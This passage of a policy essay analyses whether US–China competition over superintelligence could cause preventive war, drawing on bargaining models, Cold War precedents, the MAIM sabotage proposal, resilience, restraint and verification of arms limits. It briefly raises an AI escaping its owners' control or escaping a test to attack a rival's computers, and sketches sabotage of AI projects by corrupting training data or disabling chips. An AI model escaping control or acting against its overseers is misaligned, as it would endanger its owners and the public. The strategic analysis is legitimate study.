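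The threshold is this low partly because the formula assumes that the rising state makes take-it-or-leave-it demands and so keeps everything both sides save by not fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), the declining state makes the offers instead. With that change, and a war cost of 0.2 for the rival as well, the threshold rises to about 0.48. Real bargaining probably falls between these two cases. Powell finds more generally that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting.

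Nuclear weapons change the result because they can make *c* larger than *p*. The chance of winning can't exceed 1, so attacking has a negative value if retaliation would do more harm than the stake is worth. Waiting is never worth less than zero in this model, so the state never attacks, however large the coming shift.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that a state can lose no more than the stake by keeping the peace. Katzke and Futerman argue that a government might see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its own existence, and might also believe it could keep a limited attack from becoming a nuclear war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's two causes to the same period and finds a significant risk of war, mainly from the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear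 power over apparently harmless research, but they add that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

### Preventive war and rearmament after 1945

While the United States had the only atomic bombs, it was in almost exactly the position of the declining state. General Groves wrote in January 1946 that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic", they would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. He more often proposed threatening war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy.

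Talk of preventive war continued after American aircraft detected the Soviet test. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The administration disowned the speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

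An attack looked unattractive even before Moscow could retaliate with atomic bombs, because American planners doubted that bombing alone would win the war. In the model's terms, *p* was low and *c* included the likely loss of America's main allies.

President Truman chose to build more weapons. In October 1949 his scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, had opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test. On 31 January 1950 Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and told the Atomic Energy Commission to go ahead.

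Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov knew the Soviet programme from the inside but not Stalin's thinking, so his account is good evidence that Soviet work would have continued, but weaker evidence of how Stalin would have answered a formal offer.

On the same day, Truman ordered a review of national strategy. Paul Nitze of the State Department wrote most of the resulting secret paper, NSC 68, which was completed in April 1950. NSC 68 compared four courses: continuing existing policy, withdrawing to the Americas, preventive war, and a rapid military build-up. It rejected war because a first strike would probably not make Moscow surrender and because many Americans would find it morally repugnant. It recommended the build-up, warning that the Soviet Union would have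 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. The actual number was about 150, so this forecast was much more accurate than those made before the first Soviet test.

George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, the State Department's leading experts on the Soviet Union, thought the paper exaggerated Moscow's appetite for war. Truman also hesitated over the cost until North Korea invaded the South in June. Military spending then rose from about $14 billion in fiscal year 1950 to about $53 billion in 1953. It is hard to say how much of that increase the Soviet bomb would have caused without the Korean War.

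### The plans against China's programme

The United States went further in planning an attack on China's nuclear programme. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to make China stop, from sabotage and a naval blockade to air raids and a tactical nuclear weapon. That July President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to ask whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, visiting from Taiwan, discussed landing commandos near Chinese nuclear sites.

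On 15 September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, President Johnson's senior advisers decided to let the test happen rather than launch an unprovoked attack. They left open a strike if the United States and China were already fighting. They also left open another approach to Moscow, which also failed.

The commitment problem helps explain both the interest and the decision. China could not credibly promise to behave modestly once it had the bomb. But most analysts expected the bomb to change little between China and the United States, so *D* was low.

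States have carried out attacks like these when the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025. Iraq responded to the 1981 raid by putting far more effort into a secret uranium programme, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 war. The model overstates the value of such attacks because it assumes that war settles the dispute permanently.

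### Racing to stay ahead

If nobody can trust a stronger rival's promises, it seems safest to be the stronger side. Leopold Aschenbrenner adds that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead for safety work and then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. A mathematical model from RAND suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development. Sarah Kreps, in a collection with colleagues, even thinks speed could make war less likely. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which each side has to guess what the other can do, and argues that a faster and more open race would shorten it.

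Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence but argue that they are reasons not to race. If the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival has good reason to attack before the project is finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it might have so much power at home that democracy could not survive.

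They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war: the rival fails to understand what superintelligence would mean, does not know about the project, or believes it can still win. The last is the most realistic, but it undermines Aschenbrenner's plan, because if the race is close enough for China to believe it can win, the United States has little time for safety work. If the United States spent four months of a seven-month lead on safety, its lead would shrink to three months, and four months of safety work might not be enough.

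Competition also encourages haste. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Kreps, thinks competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. They fear officials in an AI race might accept a risk of disaster above 10 percent.

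People's views on racing depend heavily on which danger worries them more. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity were inclined to recommend action against China's AI progress.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to disable any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with spying. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail, openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and finally bomb them.

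The attacker has several advantages. No defence can reliably protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building underground would take three to five times as long. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so engineers might mistake sabotage for bad luck. Sabotage also costs much less than war, so the threat is more believable than a nuclear one. The scheme needs no treaty and little trust, and it would restrain a state about to lose control of its AI as well as one about to dominate the world.

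To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to put data centres far from cities, avoid fortifying them, and make clear in advance how they would escalate. They also want governments to let rivals inspect the data centres, so that nobody attacks one that is running an ordinary chatbot service.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no clear point at which an attack would be justified, so each side would watch the other with near paranoia. If one large training run in 20 is dangerous, and intelligence flags 90 percent of the dangerous runs and 10 percent of the harmless ones, about two-thirds of the flagged runs would be harmless.

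Mazarr also objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Sabotage might also become routine instead of remaining a threat. In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but whatever one does, the other does best by sabotaging it.

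Sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. If each successful attack delayed the leader by two months, it would take six attacks a year to stop its progress completely. Four attacks would let a rival seven months behind catch up within the year, provided nobody sabotaged the rival in return. Spying and some covert sabotage seem likely whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a doctrine, but one nuclear power's open threat to bomb another's data centres is much harder to believe.

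### Riding out the shift

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States aim to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to quickly counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is attractive because it doesn't depend on correctly forecasting when AGI will arrive or which country will have it.

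Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is similar. He would combine resilience with promises not to attack the other side's AI projects, better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. A state could hide, disperse and defend its data centres, and grid operators and hospitals could practise working through attacks. In the model, these measures reduce *D*, because a rival's lead does less damage, and they make an attack on the defender's AI industry less likely to succeed.

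The main weakness is that preparation may take too long. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, and Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the Rideout strategy, wrote in 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s. Several forecasters now expect AGI much sooner. A country can repair software in weeks, but replacing a power grid's transformers or dispersing an industry takes years. If the shift came within months, much of the protection would not be ready.

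Resilience also conflicts with MAIM. A government might bury its data centres only to protect them, but a rival that relies on being able to disable them could conclude that the government is preparing a rush to superintelligence. States would have to choose between resilience and MAIM. Resilience seems better, because many resilience measures would also help against criminals, accidents and ordinary wars.

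### Showing restraint

The stronger state could try to solve the commitment problem directly by showing that it would not use its advantage to threaten a rival's survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons why this is difficult. First, a penalty for breaking the commitment that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and more powerful. Second, leaders get replaced, and even those who stay may change their minds when domination becomes possible.

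Breaking a public promise is embarrassing, but embarrassment is a weak deterrent when the gain is lasting supremacy. Patell and Guest therefore also look for steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States itself to launch an attack. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behaviour. However, a rival would have to wonder whether there was a second model without those rules.

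They accept that credible restraint is very hard if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. If the rival is unsure, a modest reassurance may be enough. Suppose the declining state in the earlier example sees an even chance that its rival will gain an AI capability that could cut the declining state's chance of winning by 25 points. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the rival would exploit this capability, its expected loss is 10 points, which is above the threshold of about 8. If reassurance lowers that chance to 60 percent, the expected loss falls to 7.5 points and the declining state no longer attacks.

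Fearon points out that European powers that gained territory sometimes reassured their rivals by letting them gain some too, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack. The equivalent today might be to sell China more chips or share the benefits of the best models, which would work against the purpose of export controls. The United States therefore can't reassure China as much as possible without shortening its own lead.

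### Negotiating limits

Whether the two countries could agree to stop short of superintelligence depends on what each would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman think each would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to, a situation they call a trust dilemma. The numbers below illustrate it from one country's point of view.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
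| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

A country with these preferences should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Inspections can provide that confidence. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the country would do better to race whatever its rival did, and an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections. Whether to use 3 or 5 depends largely on how likely the winner seems to be able to control what it had built. For example, if racing alone carried a one-in-five chance of a disaster worth −5 and otherwise paid 5, its expected value would be 3.

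Experts disagree about how well inspections could work. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from commercial AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. Inspections have worked in the past under these conditions. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into both sides' most valuable secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead form a cartel that requires military AI to carry visible marks or run on distinct hardware.

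Vaynman and Volpe are probably closer to the truth about today's industry, in which the same company, chips and model can serve office workers and armies. Katzke and Futerman's claim would become more plausible if a government moved the work to a dedicated site. A training run releases nothing like the radioactive debris that Fermi and Rabi could rely on to expose a cheat. Rendall and colleagues point out that better algorithms would also gradually weaken any limit on computing power.

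### What governments have agreed

By December 2026, the United States and China had made several statements about AI but had no treaty limiting it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

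Other commitments cover companies or smaller groups of countries. Six American companies have agreed with the White House to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. The Next Web reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. The United States and China did not sign it.

| Commitment | What it promises | What a rival government can check |
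|---|---|---|
| US–China, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Almost nothing, because launch procedures are secret |
| US–China, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Whether the other side turns up and answers |
| US–China, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", in Trump's words, and human control of AI, in China's | Nothing, because there are no detailed terms |
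| White House and six companies, 2026 | Safety teams and outside auditors | Only what the companies or auditors publish |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside tests "where appropriate" and shared alerts | Little, because it sets no deadlines or common limits |

Human control of weapons is especially hard to verify, because a drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the need for approval.

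The two governments could more easily check limits on very large data centres. Satellites already show each side most of the other's big sites. But checking how the chips there are used would take on-site sensors or inspectors, which neither government has agreed to. China has never accepted inspections of its nuclear forces under an arms control treaty, so admitting inspectors to its best AI laboratories would be a large step.

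Some forms of cooperation need much less verification, because each side gains from them even if the other cheats. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, since a stolen Soviet warhead would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing methods for keeping AI under control for the same reason. But a method for making a model follow instructions reliably can also make it a better weapon.

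The incident channel could help if one side's AI escaped a test and attacked the other's computers, which might otherwise look like the start of a war. But the channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.
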